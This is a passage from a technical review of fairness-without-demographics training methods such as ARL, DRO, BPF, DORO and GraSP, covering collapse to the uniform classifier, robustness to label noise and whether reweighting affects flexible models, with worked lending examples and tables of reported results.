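$$\lambda(x,y)=\frac{1}{p(y\mid x)}$$

No probability exceeds 1, so each of these weights is at least 1. At each $x$, one label contributes $p\cdot\frac1p=1$ to the average weight and the other contributes $(1-p)\cdot\frac{1}{1-p}=1$, so the average is 2. The adversary can therefore choose these weights. In the example where 10% of labels go against the majority, the weights are 10 for the less common label and about 1.11 for the other.

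Both labels now have the same total weight at every $x$. For people with features $x$, the learner's weighted loss is

$$-\log h(x)-\log\big(1-h(x)\big)$$

which has its only minimum at $h(x)=\tfrac12$, where it equals $2\log 2$. Any classifier that predicts something else does worse against these weights. The uniform classifier, with a loss of $\log 2$ for everyone, scores exactly $2\log 2$ against any weights that average 2. It is therefore the only solution of ARL's objective under these conditions.

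The weight rule lets the adversary direct half of the total weight, which is always enough to cause complete collapse when there are two classes. In the example, the adversary needs only 0.8 units of extra weight for each unit of fixed weight, and ARL supplies 1. A rule that supplied less than 0.8 would prevent complete collapse in this case. With three classes, the fixed weight would offer some protection if one class made up more than two thirds of the people at every $x$.

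A linear adversary generally cannot produce these weights. If a feature makes a positive outcome more likely, the adversary would have to use it to lower the scores of positive examples and raise those of negative ones, but a linear adversary moves both in the same direction. It can balance the two classes across the whole dataset, but not separately at every $x$. Adding a hidden layer removes this restriction. The adversary's limited capacity, not the minimum weight, therefore protects the published version of ARL from collapse.

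The derivation describes the equilibrium in a whole population, which real training may not reach. In a finite dataset, most people may have a unique combination of features, so both labels rarely occur at the same $x$. The adversary can then balance the labels only among people with similar features, and a flexible enough learner may memorise the labels instead of predicting 0.5.

Martinez and colleagues tested ARL with adversaries of one or two hidden layers, each with 256 or 512 units. A high-capacity version, in which the adversary also received the learner's internal features, produced results much closer to the uniform classifier's on most datasets. On MIMIC-III, where the task is to use intensive-care notes to predict deaths, the reported ARL model had an accuracy of exactly 50% for every ethnic group. Martinez and colleagues calculated accuracy by drawing a class at random according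 to the predicted probabilities, so 50% is the uniform classifier's score.

These experiments support the theory, but they are not a fair test of ARL as Lahoti and colleagues recommend it, because none of the adversaries was linear and every method had the same learning rate. A partial collapse might not show in Lahoti and colleagues' own AUC figures, since AUC would not change if all the predictions moved close to 0.5 but stayed in the same order.

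### Blind Pareto Fairness

The remedy that Martinez and colleagues propose, Blind Pareto Fairness (BPF), has an explicit minimum group size. It replaces the adversary's network with one number $a_i$ for each example, which measures how far that example belongs to the worst-off group:

$$\min_h\ \max_a\ \frac{1}{n\rho}\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i\,\ell(h(x_i),y_i),\qquad \epsilon\le a_i\le 1,\qquad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i=\rho$$

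The last condition fixes the group's size at $\rho$. The small positive number $\epsilon$ keeps every example in training. DRO ignores people whose loss is below its threshold, even when it could serve them better without harming the worst-off. BPF avoids this, and "Pareto" in its name refers to the requirement that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse.

Training starts with every $a_i$ equal to $\rho$. In each round, the algorithm increases each example's running total by an amount proportional to its current loss, then sets $a$ to the permitted values closest to those totals. The learner then trains for one pass through the data with these weights. Because the totals accumulate, the adversary responds to the whole history of losses, which keeps its regret low.

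Martinez and colleagues prove that the gap between the worst-case loss and the best achievable one shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, up to a factor for how well the learner solves each round's problem. The guarantee applies to a model drawn at random from all the rounds. In practice they keep only the last model, and a single pass of gradient descent may not come close to solving a round's problem. The theory is stronger than ARL's but does not strictly cover the classifier a developer would use.

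The lending example shows how the minimum group size affects an unrestricted classifier's predictions. Ordinary training gives the 200 borrowers who scored between 30 and 50 a 10% chance of repaying. Protecting every group that makes up at least 10% of all borrowers raises this to 20%, because the worst-off 100 people are the 20 who repaid and 80 of those who did not. A minimum size of 5% raises it to 40%, and any minimum of 4% or less raises it to 50%.

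Martinez and colleagues report the following accuracies on Adult for White and Black people. ARL has no setting for group size, so for each size they used the version of ARL that performed best on the worst-off group of that size.

| Minimum group size | ARL (White / Black) | DRO (White / Black) | BPF (White / Black) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 52.1% / 51.9% | 55.5% / 57.0% | 62.3% / 67.5% |
| 25% | 60.3% / 65.9% | 57.4% / 59.4% | 65.0% / 69.7% |
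| 40% | 68.6% / 77.5% | 80.2% / 88.0% | 80.2% / 88.0% |

BPF did better than DRO at the two smaller sizes but not at 40%. On the law school data, however, both methods had an accuracy of 64.5% in the worst-off 15%, compared with 48.0% for ARL. On COMPAS, DRO was ahead of BPF, by 41.5% to 41.0%.

At a group size of 15%, about half the members of BPF's worst-off group on Adult were high earners, compared with roughly a quarter of the population. The lemma predicts this balancing of labels. Black people made up 5.6% of the group but 9.6% of the population, so they were underrepresented in the group that BPF prioritizes.

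### A second network for DRO

P-DRO restricts the adversary by making it a generative model, which assigns a probability to each possible example. For text, Michel and colleagues used a small language model similar to GPT-2. An example's weight is its probability under the adversary divided by its probability under a copy fitted to the original data. The two models start out identical, so the first step is the same as in ordinary training. A limit on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, keeps the adversary close to the real data.

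They first tested the idea on 10,000 artificial points of two types, one 50 times as common as the other. With no limit on the adversary, the game diverged every time and accuracy fell to 50%. A KL limit raised accuracy on the worse-served type to 58%, compared with 50% under ordinary training, but the standard deviation over ten runs was 9 points. A further change to the adversary's objective raised accuracy on that type to 64%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points.

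The realistic test of P-DRO was detecting toxic tweets, with groups defined by the class label and the dialect that another classifier assigned to the tweet. On a set of 25,000 tweets, P-DRO raised the worst group's accuracy from 53% to 69% with no loss of average accuracy, compared with 74.5% for training with known groups. On a set of 100,000 tweets, it raised the worst group's accuracy from 20% to 30%, with large differences between runs. Michel and colleagues' later method, RP-DRO, reached 54% on the larger set, close to the 55% with known groups, though average accuracy fell from 82% to 77%. On telling blond from dark hair in photographs of faces, RP-DRO reached 56% for the worst group, compared with 89% for training with known groups.

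RP-DRO's adversaries were far from simple, since most had nearly the same architecture as the classifier. Two other things restrained them: the KL penalty and the equal number of steps. The penalty alone would keep an unrestricted adversary from causing complete collapse. At the equilibrium, an example's weight is proportional to $e^{\ell/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty. If the true odds of the common label are $M$ to 1, the learner's best prediction then has odds of

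$$M^{\tau/(1+\tau)}$$

This formula follows from their objective but does not appear in their paper. When 10% of labels disagree with the majority, $M$ is 9. A penalty of 1 then gives the common label a probability of 0.75, and a penalty of 0.1 gives it 0.55. Michel and colleagues tried values down to 0.001, so when the penalty was weak, the limited number of steps probably did much to prevent collapse.

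### Choosing the group size, or doing without it

BPF's size setting specifies the minimum group size directly, which is hard to work out from an architecture such as "two hidden layers of 256 units". Someone still has to choose that size, and Martinez and colleagues suggest that a policymaker could decide how much accuracy to give up, then search for the smallest group size that stays within that limit.

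Li and colleagues, who proposed estimating the size of a known group with an anonymous survey, also changed how training uses that size. Their method, intrinsic reweighting (IRW), selects that share of examples with the highest losses and computes the gradient of their average loss. It then gives more weight to examples whose own gradients point in a similar direction. A high-loss example gets little weight if training on it would not help the others.

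They set the size to that of the smallest group in each dataset and measured accuracy for the worst-off known group. The last column gives results for a method that trains with group labels.

| Dataset | Size setting | DRO | BPF | IRW | With group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 4.8% | 69.7% | 76.9% | 79.8% | 81.2% |
| Law school | 2.7% | 56.1% | 75.9% | 77.4% | 78.7% |
| COMPAS | 9.5% | 47.7% | 56.4% | 64.6% | 63.9% |

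All three sizes are probably well below the critical size, yet BPF and IRW did not produce useless classifiers. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues count a prediction as correct if it is on the right side of 0.5, so a classifier that predicts 0.51 and 0.49 can score as well as a confident one. Training may also have ended before reaching the equilibrium.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior*, drop the size setting altogether. Their method, VFair, minimises the standard deviation of the losses while keeping the average loss as low as possible. If everyone had the same loss, no group could do worse than another. On its own, this goal would again favour the uniform classifier, which is why they give priority to the average. With mean loss $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, example $i$ has the weight

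$$w_i=\lambda+\frac{\ell_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

In each step, the method makes $\lambda$ large enough that reducing the spread does not raise the average loss.

This rules out collapse but leaves little room to improve fairness. If only one classifier has the lowest average loss, VFair has to produce it, just as ordinary training would. Large networks leave more room because many parameter settings give nearly the same average loss. Even so, Wang and colleagues found clear gains in fairness when predicting quantities, but usually not in classification.

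### Tuning without group labels

A developer without group labels cannot pick the settings that work best for the worst-off group, so Lahoti and colleagues chose settings by overall AUC. This guards against complete collapse, since a classifier that makes a constant prediction has an AUC of 0.5, but it may also favour an adversary that changes little. This problem did not arise on Adult and LSAC, because ARL raised overall AUC as well.

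Michel and colleagues devised a criterion that uses the adversaries to choose a classifier. During training, the developer saves copies of the classifier and the adversary at regular intervals. The developer then computes each saved classifier's validation loss under every saved adversary's weights and keeps the classifier whose highest weighted loss is lowest. The search excludes adversaries whose weighted data differ too much from the real data, because a worst case over unrestricted adversaries would again favour the uniform classifier. An ARL developer could do the same by saving the adversaries instead of discarding them.

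Using this criterion to decide when to stop training raised worst-group accuracy on the film reviews from 0% to 31%. Using group labels instead gave 51%. The criterion's benefit for choosing other settings was uncertain, because worst-group accuracy was 36% with the criterion and 31% with average accuracy, with standard deviations of about 12 points.

Even a few group labels can help in choosing when to stop training and which settings to use. On the larger set of tweets, Michel and colleagues also made these choices using dialect labels on the validation data alone. Ordinary training then reached 34% for the worst group, more than the 30% P-DRO had reached without any labels, and P-DRO rose to 48%. But on the smaller set, the labels made no difference to ordinary training, and P-DRO fell from 69% to 63%.

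## Telling poorly served people from wrong labels

A classifier can have a high loss on an example because it performs poorly for that person's group or because the recorded class label is wrong. Examples from a poorly served group need more weight, while mislabeled examples should get less weight or none. *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering* (Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues, 2022) points out that methods for protecting unknown groups concentrate on high-loss examples, while methods for coping with wrong labels tend to ignore those examples.

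The lending example shows why scores and class labels may not be enough to tell poorly served people from wrong labels. Of the 200 borrowers who scored between 30 and 50, 20 repaid, all of them in the small group. The lender's records would look the same if nobody who scored below 50 had repaid and a clerk had entered 20 defaults as repayments. Max-min fairness calls for a cut-off of 40 if the records are right, but the cut-off should stay at 50 if the clerk made mistakes.

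Zhai and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose model A has a loss of 0 on 95% of the data and 4 on the other 5%, while model B has a loss of 1 on everything. If the 5% are labeled correctly, the worst-served tenth of the data has an average loss of 2 under A and 1 under B, so B is better. If the 5% are mislabeled, A is better because its loss on the correctly labeled data is 0, while B's is 1. The training data are identical in both cases, so every method has to assume something about what wrong labels look like. Lahoti and colleagues assume that wrong labels are scattered and that a poorly served group occupies a region that a simple function can describe.

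### Random errors

Suppose the lender's system flips one class label in ten at random. Ordinary training copes fairly well with this. If a share $\eta$ of labels flips, people whose true chance of repaying is $p$ appear in the records to have a chance of

$$\eta+(1-2\eta)\,p$$

With $\eta=0.1$, a chance of 90% becomes 82% and a chance of 10% becomes 18%. As long as $\eta$ is below one half, the ranking of borrowers does not change, so in principle the AUC does not change either.

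The main danger is that a flexible model memorises the wrong labels. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes a network trained to classify tissue images when half the training labels were randomly wrong. Its test accuracy peaked at 93.8%, then fell to 52.3% by the end of training.

Weighting by loss makes random errors much more harmful. At a cut-off of 50, the classifier now disagrees with the records for 116 borrowers. Of these, 18 are small-group borrowers whom it misjudges, and 98 have wrong labels. A method that raises the weight of every high-loss example therefore puts most of the extra weight on borrowers with wrong labels.

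An adversary restricted to the scores should do better. It would find disagreement with the records for 18% of borrowers scoring between 30 and 50 and 10% everywhere else, so it would pick the right range.

But ARL's adversary also takes the class label as an input, which weakens this argument because random errors then form a describable region. For example, the function "scored above 50, and recorded as a default" picks out 50 borrowers, all with wrong labels. In the earlier calculation, an adversary that could mark any 20-point band within one class led the learner to the max-min cut-off of 40. If a single borrower with a score of 90 were wrongly recorded as a default, the adversary could mark that person alone. The worst-case term would then be 1 at every cut-off below 90, and the learner would go back to 50.

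A linear adversary probably protects ARL in practice because it responds to many people at once. The 48 false repayments below the cut-off push its coefficients one way and the 50 false defaults above the cut-off push them the other way, so they largely cancel. The 18 misjudged borrowers all push in the same direction. This protection depends on the errors being balanced and the adversary staying simple, and does not follow from the definition of an identifiable group.

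### Errors concentrated in one region

Now suppose the only errors come from a software fault, which records 40 of the 100 borrowers with scores between 50 and 60 as defaults, although all 100 repaid. Under ordinary training, raising the cut-off by one point would remove four recorded errors and add six, so the cut-off stays at 50. If the adversary doubles the weight of the false defaults, the same change removes eight units of loss and adds six, so the cut-off rises to 60 and the lender turns away 100 people who would have repaid.

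ARL cannot prevent this, because the false defaults form the kind of group it is designed to find. If those 40 people really had defaulted, the adversary would have given them the same weights.

Even ordinary training is less accurate when the chance of a wrong label depends on the image. With half the labels wrong, the best accuracy on the tissue images was 76.6% for these errors and 93.8% for random ones. With a fifth of the labels wrong, the difference was small (93.3% and 94.4%).

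### Labels biased against a group

Sometimes the chance of a wrong label depends on the person's group. *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (2023) calls this group-dependent noise and links it to discrimination. An arrest record is an example, if police are quicker to arrest members of one group.

Suppose two groups of equal size have identical features, and 20% of the people in each reoffend. The records are accurate for one group, but the other has a recorded rate of 30% because police also arrested people who had done nothing. Ordinary training predicts 25% for everyone. The over-policed group has the higher loss on the recorded labels, so max-min training concentrates on it and raises the prediction to 30% for everyone.

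| Prediction | Recorded loss, over-policed group | True loss, over-policed group |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (ordinary training) | 0.617 | 0.507 |
| 30% (max-min) | 0.611 | 0.526 |

The extra weight makes the classifier fit the biased labels more closely, so the group's recorded loss falls while its true loss rises. A developer whose test data came from the same police records would conclude that the method had helped. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) also warns that training on wrong labels can make a classifier look fair when it is not.

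One remedy is to correct the labels before training. *Fair-OBNC* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2024) does this, aiming for demographic parity, or equal rates of positive outcomes across groups. In tests with artificial label errors, its corrections raised demographic parity by an average of 150% compared with training on the uncorrected labels. But an organisation cannot measure demographic parity without group labels, and pursuing it makes sense as a correction only if the groups' true rates are similar.

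They give COMPAS as an example of biased labels, saying that more African-American offenders are wrongly labelled as high-risk. But that describes the commercial tool's scores, and the class label ARL uses on this dataset is re-arrest. Re-arrest may be biased too, but that is a separate question.

### Flipping labels and changing the share of women

To test the effect of wrong labels, Lahoti and colleagues randomly flipped the class labels of a growing share of the Adult training examples, then measured the AUC for women on a test set with no added errors. They repeated this ten times and set DRO's minimum group size, $\alpha$, to 0.2.

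ARL and DRO performed almost identically until more than 20% of the labels were flipped. After that, DRO's AUC dropped sharply and ARL did better, although wrong labels hurt both methods. Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge that when a prediction disagrees with a label, neither method can tell whether the label is wrong.

The position of the drop may depend on $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, DRO is meant to protect the worst-served fifth of the data, and once a fifth of the labels are wrong, that fifth can consist entirely of errors. However, the formula of Hashimoto and colleagues concentrates on a much smaller share of the data than $\alpha$ suggests, so fewer wrong labels could have been enough to fill it. Repeating the test with a different $\alpha$ would show whether the drop moves with $\alpha$.

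ARL did not beat DRO when 5% or 10% of the labels were wrong, which is a more realistic amount than 30%. It should have if its adversary could distinguish scattered errors from a poorly served region. Lahoti and colleagues call the experiment a test of "label bias", but they flipped labels uniformly at random, so it provides no evidence about errors concentrated in one region or labels biased against women.

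In a companion experiment, Lahoti and colleagues changed the share of women in the training data by duplicating or removing examples while keeping the total fixed. ARL had the highest AUC for women at every share, and DRO also performed well. Under ordinary training, the AUC for women fell as their share rose. The researchers attribute this to the experiment's design, since copies of the same women replaced distinct men, so the training data contained less information.

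This is reasonable evidence that ARL does not depend on a particular group size. It is weaker evidence that ARL protects a badly served group, since ordinary training on the original data gave women and men the same AUC. It is also hard to reconcile with the label-flip experiment, because data with very few flipped labels are almost the same as data with the natural share of women, yet ARL clearly beat DRO in one experiment and roughly tied with it in the other. Different DRO settings may explain this.

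### Discarding the highest losses

Zhai and colleagues began with an experiment on COMPAS. They trained a model in the ordinary way, removed the 200 training examples with the highest loss, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049. On the original data, DRO was less accurate than ordinary training and its accuracy fluctuated. On the reduced data, it was accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ordinary training did only slightly worse, but DRO became inaccurate and unstable again.

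Their method, DORO, builds this filter into training. In each batch, it ignores the share $\epsilon$ of examples with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. They tested it with the chi-squared version of DRO and with a version that minimises the average loss of the worst-served share $\alpha$. The table gives accuracy for the worst-served known group. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and in CivilComments it is to detect toxic online comments.

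| Dataset | Ordinary training | Chi-squared DRO | With DORO | Worst-share DRO | With DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 67.3% | 69.2% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 67.8% | 68.3% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 65.6% | 67.2% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

DORO improved on DRO in every case, but on COMPAS it was barely better than ordinary training, even though the best setting ignored 20% of each batch. All these figures also depend on group labels, which Zhai and colleagues used on the validation data to choose the best model. When they chose by average accuracy instead, the worst-share version of DORO fell from 72.2% to 45.4% on CelebA, slightly below ordinary training at 45.8%, and the chi-squared version fell to 22.1%. A developer with no group labels would therefore have gained nothing from DORO on CelebA.

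Zeng and colleagues object that DORO assumes people with wrong labels have higher losses than people in the minority. If that is false, DORO discards the people it should protect. In the lending example, ignoring the highest-loss 2% at a cut-off of 50 removes exactly the 20 misjudged borrowers, and the classifier then appears perfect.

The risk is realistic on CelebA, where blond men make up about 0.9% of the training data and one of the best settings ignored 1% of each batch. Research on image classification supports the objection. *Understanding and Mitigating the Bias in Sample Selection* (2024) found that methods for selecting correctly labelled examples worked worse for rare classes, and that repeated selection increased the imbalance.

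Zhai and colleagues reply in part that DORO sorts the examples afresh in each batch, so it can use an example later if its loss falls. On CelebA, ignoring a small share of the examples raised the worst group's accuracy, and ignoring more lowered it. However, the researchers needed group labels to find the right share. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* adds that DORO's algorithm has no convergence guarantee and that its filter can fail even when the task is only to estimate an average.

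Zhai and colleagues suggest that the same idea could work with adversarial reweighting, but they did not try it. Filtering before the adversary sets its weights would remove isolated errors, but also any minority that the classifier gets badly wrong.

### Using uncertainty, neighbours or gradients

Some methods use a signal that depends less directly on the recorded label. *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) uses the classifier's uncertainty. Its method, END, trains a first model with a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels and a penalty on overconfidence. It then adds copies of the examples that model is most uncertain about and trains a second model on the enlarged dataset.

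They compared END with Just Train Twice (JTT), which makes extra copies of the examples that a first model gets wrong. Waterbirds contains pictures of land and water birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds. The table shows accuracy for the worst-served group after labels were randomly flipped.

| Flipped labels | Waterbirds: ordinary / JTT / END | CelebA: ordinary / JTT / END |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.7% / 84.6% / 82.8% | 48.7% / 82.2% / 82.6% |
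| 10% | 64.8% / 56.5% / 84.2% | 47.7% / 74.8% / 79.7% |
| 20% | 64.9% / 6.0% / 83.2% | 48.0% / 24.5% / 81.1% |
| 30% | 62.9% / 2.7% / 81.8% | 48.5% / 15.1% / 77.8% |

With 20% of the labels wrong, JTT did far worse than ordinary training, while END's performance barely dropped. JTT's result is a concern for any method that gives extra weight to mistakes, though ARL's linear adversary does so less directly and Oh and colleagues did not test ARL.

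However, uncertainty would not help in the lending example. The classifier is uncertain about everyone who scored between 30 and 50, so END would copy all 200. Lowering the cut-off would still add nine errors for each one it removed. END works better for groups that the features can distinguish, such as water birds on land, than for groups that share the same features but differ in their outcomes.

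Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, correct the labels first. They explain that a loss that resists wrong labels is not enough for methods like JTT, because a good model will predict the true label and the mislabelled example will still count as a mistake. They replace each label with the majority label among the most similar examples, measuring similarity by a trained network's internal features. This assumes that the classes form well-separated clusters. In the lending example, 90% of each borrower's neighbours between 30 and 50 defaulted, so the vote would turn the small group's 20 repayments into defaults.

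*Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) instead follows each example through training and treats its label as probably correct if the model's confidence in that label keeps growing relative to every other class. This could keep examples that are merely slow to learn, but it would not keep the 20 borrowers, because a classifier that starts by giving everyone a 50% chance of repaying and settles at 10% for people with their scores becomes less confident that they repaid.

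Zeng and colleagues offer their own answer to the problem they found in DORO. Their method, GraSP, compares gradients, which show how each example would change the model. For logistic regression, where $p$ is the predicted probability of class 1, the gradient is

$$(p-y)\begin{bmatrix}x\\1\end{bmatrix}$$

or the prediction error multiplied by the features. Correctly classified examples have gradients near zero. Members of a badly served group have large gradients that point in similar directions, so they form a cluster, while a randomly mislabelled example tends to be on its own. GraSP discards the isolated examples, treats the clusters as groups, and trains for the worst-off of them.

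On artificial data with 5% of the labels flipped, GraSP reached 80% accuracy for the worst group, compared with 60% for DORO and 53% for ordinary training. It made almost no difference on COMPAS, the real dataset where wrong labels are the main suspected problem, reaching 47.4% compared with 47.1% for both of the others. Clustering also cannot detect label errors that are concentrated in one group. The 40 borrowers with false defaults would have similar gradients, so GraSP would treat them as a group to protect.

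### Weights designed for wrong labels

Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues (2025), in *LiLAW*, keep every example and learn a weighting rule with only three parameters. Let $s$ be the probability the classifier gives to the recorded class, and $m$ the highest probability it gives to any class. The weight is

$$w=\sigma(\alpha s-m)+\sigma(m-\beta s)+e^{-(\delta s-m)^2/2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The three terms respond mainly to examples on which the classifier agrees with the record, those on which it confidently disagrees, and those in between. The parameters $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\delta$ are the same for every example.

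No LiLAW weight can exceed 3. If all three parameters are 1, an example has a weight of 2 when the classifier predicts its label, and 1.73 when a two-class classifier gives that label a probability of 10%. After each training batch, LiLAW changes the parameters slightly to lower the weighted loss on a validation batch, which may contain wrong labels. ARL's adversary is instead trained to raise the weighted loss.

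LiLAW is most useful when many labels are wrong. On CIFAR-100, a collection of everyday images, it raised accuracy from 75.2% to 76.6% with half the labels flipped and made no difference with none flipped. On ten medical image datasets with half the labels flipped, the gains ranged from 0.4 to 20.4 percentage points. The supporting theory assumes that errors depend only on the true class, and that each class is labeled correctly more often than it is mislabeled as any other class. Labels biased against a group violate the first assumption.

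Moturu and colleagues also measured fairness on Adult. The classifier identified a smaller share of high earners among women than among men, and LiLAW reduced this gap from 5.2 points to 2.5. The gap between Black and White people stayed at 7.4 points. American Indians went from 2.9 points ahead of White people to 11.4 points behind, though the test data included only 94 of them, and results for so small a group can vary a lot. Moturu and colleagues added no wrong labels in this experiment, and their experiments with flipped labels measured only overall performance, so they did not test whether LiLAW protects a minority when some labels are wrong.

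## Whether reweighting changes a flexible model

ARL can help a badly served group only if the adversary's weights lead to a different classifier. They may not if the classifier can fit every training example. A classifier with zero loss on every example has zero weighted loss whatever the weights are, so it minimizes both ARL's objective and the ordinary training loss. Wen, Yu and Greiner (2014), in *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions*, warned that reweighting does not always help, because test error also depends on whether the family of models suits the data.

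Cross-entropy never reaches exactly zero, so example weights always affect the path of training to some degree. It is harder to determine how much of that effect remains at the end.

### Two borrowers and a weight of ten

Suppose a lender trains a logistic regression on two borrowers. One scored 40 and defaulted, and the other scored 60 and repaid. Any cut-off between 40 and 60 classifies both correctly. With equal weights, the cut-off is 50 throughout training. The table shows what happens if the borrower who repaid has a weight of ten. The calculation rescales the scores so that 40 becomes −1 and 60 becomes 1, starts both parameters at 0 and uses a learning rate of 0.005.

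| Training steps | Cut-off, equal weights | Cut-off, weight of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 43.4 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 46.5 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 48.0 |
| 100,000 | 50 | 48.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 48.9 |

The model's score for a borrower is $ax+b$, so the cut-off, where the score is zero, is at $x=-b/a$. A steeper slope $a$ always lowers both losses, so $a$ keeps growing. The weight affects $b$, which settles near $\tfrac12\ln 10$, or about 1.15. As $a$ grows, $b/a$ shrinks towards zero and the cut-off moves back towards 50.

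With more features, gradient descent on separable data approaches the *maximum-margin* boundary, which is as far as possible from the nearest examples of either class. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain that weights do not move this boundary because a weight of ten is equivalent to ten copies of the same example, and copies do not change which points are nearest. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, analyse the effect formally and extend the analysis to weights that the model learns during training.

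ARL's adversary would bring the cut-off back sooner. With a weight of ten, the borrower who repaid has a lower loss than the one who defaulted, so the adversary would move weight to the defaulter until the two losses were equal, which happens at a cut-off of 50.

The original lending example behaves differently because no single cut-off fits all 1,000 borrowers. There, a weight of ten on the small group lowers the cut-off, and further training does not undo the change. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, give the similar case of a straight line fitted to curved data, where some error is unavoidable and the weights determine where it falls.

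A flexible model could fit all 1,000 borrowers, for example by giving each applicant the outcome of the past borrower with the closest score. It would have zero training error in both groups, and weights would not change it. But it would approve only about one in ten new applicants who score between 30 and 50, from either group. The small group's error rate would be about 18%, barely below the 20% at a cut-off of 50. A model with zero training error can therefore still serve the small group badly, and the adversary has no training errors to correct.

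### Weights that fade in image and text classifiers

Byrd and Lipton tested whether the same thing happens in realistic neural networks. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each from CIFAR-10, and weighted the two classes at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. They trained each network for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data, and ran every setting from nine random starting points.

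Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of test images that the network classified as dogs. By the end, for most of the weight ratios, that share was indistinguishable from the share without weighting. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on a test image's label, compared with 78% of networks with the same weights but different random starting points. The first figure is slightly inflated because each of the 17 models was a majority vote over nine runs. Even so, changing the weights by a factor of thousands apparently affected the predicted labels no more than changing the starting point did.

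These class weights were fixed, whereas ARL learns its weights adversarially. The comparison is still fairly close, because ARL's weights on Adult also differed mainly by class, at a ratio of only about 4:1.

Byrd and Lipton then flipped 5% of the training labels in each class, so that the true classes overlapped. The weights still had little effect, because the network could memorise the flipped labels. The effect of weights therefore depends on whether the model can fit the training sample, and overlap between the classes is not enough to preserve it.

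An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, preserved some of the weights' effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. The weights had a lasting effect in a residual network, but it disappeared when Byrd and Lipton removed batch normalisation, a step that rescales the values inside the network. They could not explain why. They also object that under an L2 penalty the strength of the weighting depends on the size of the penalty, an unrelated setting, so a developer cannot tell what size gives the intended effect.

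They found the same fading in BERT, a pretrained language model, when they fine-tuned it to recognise paraphrases. But the results with the more extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to stabilise, and developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four.

### Regularisation and the worst-off group

Byrd and Lipton did not measure how well the models performed on particular groups. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) did so in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, using *group DRO*, which applies the max-min game to known groups. They fine-tuned pretrained image networks on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The smallest groups had very few examples; in Waterbirds, only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed water birds on land.

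The table gives test accuracy for the worst-off group.

| Training | Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, to convergence | Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| | CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| | MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong L2 penalty | Waterbirds | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| | CelebA | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| | CelebA | 25.0% | 88.3% |
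| | MultiNLI | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard settings, both methods classified at least 99% of the worst-off group's training examples correctly on every dataset, but the networks did worse on new examples from the same groups. Sagawa and colleagues write that group DRO brought no improvement in this setting, but their figures show a gain of 17 points on Waterbirds, almost none on MultiNLI and none on CelebA.

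A strong penalty or early stopping prevents the network from fitting every example, so it must make errors on some group, and the weights again determine which one. But the gaps in the lower rows exaggerate the benefit, because these restrictions also made ordinary training much worse for the smallest groups on the two image datasets. Sagawa and colleagues also made a better comparison, tuning each method separately. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was then 91.4% on Waterbirds, 88.9% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI, compared with 63.7%, 47.8% and 66.4% for ordinary training. Its average accuracy was between 1.4 and 3.5 points lower.

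In the same comparison, sampling every group equally often, which amounts to giving each group a fixed weight, reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, but only 64.8% on MultiNLI, slightly below ordinary training. Most of the benefit on the image datasets therefore did not require weights that respond to losses.

This is strong evidence that example weights can matter in large pretrained networks, but the problem was much easier than the one ARL addresses. Sagawa and colleagues knew every training example's group and used worst-group accuracy on validation data to decide when to stop training.

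### A theorem about reweighting

In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) try to explain these results for any method that weights each example at every training step and updates the model to lower the weighted loss. The weights may change from step to step. ARL fits this description, although the examples they discuss are fixed weights and versions of DRO.

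Their argument is simplest for a linear model with squared error. Each training step changes the parameters by a weighted sum of the examples' feature vectors. Reweighting changes the proportions in that sum, but the parameters can still move only within the span of those vectors. If there are more parameters than examples and the vectors are linearly independent, exactly one reachable set of parameters fits every example. So if reweighted training reaches zero training loss, it ends at the same parameters as ordinary training from the same start.

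This step holds no matter how the weights change. To prove that the training loss falls to zero, Zhai and colleagues assume that every weight eventually settles at a positive constant and that the learning rate is small. Under the same assumption, they prove that the predictions of a neural network trained with reweighting approach those of one trained without it as the networks become wider.

ARL uses cross-entropy, and for that loss their results are weaker:

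| Model | What the weights must do | Result |
|---|---|---|
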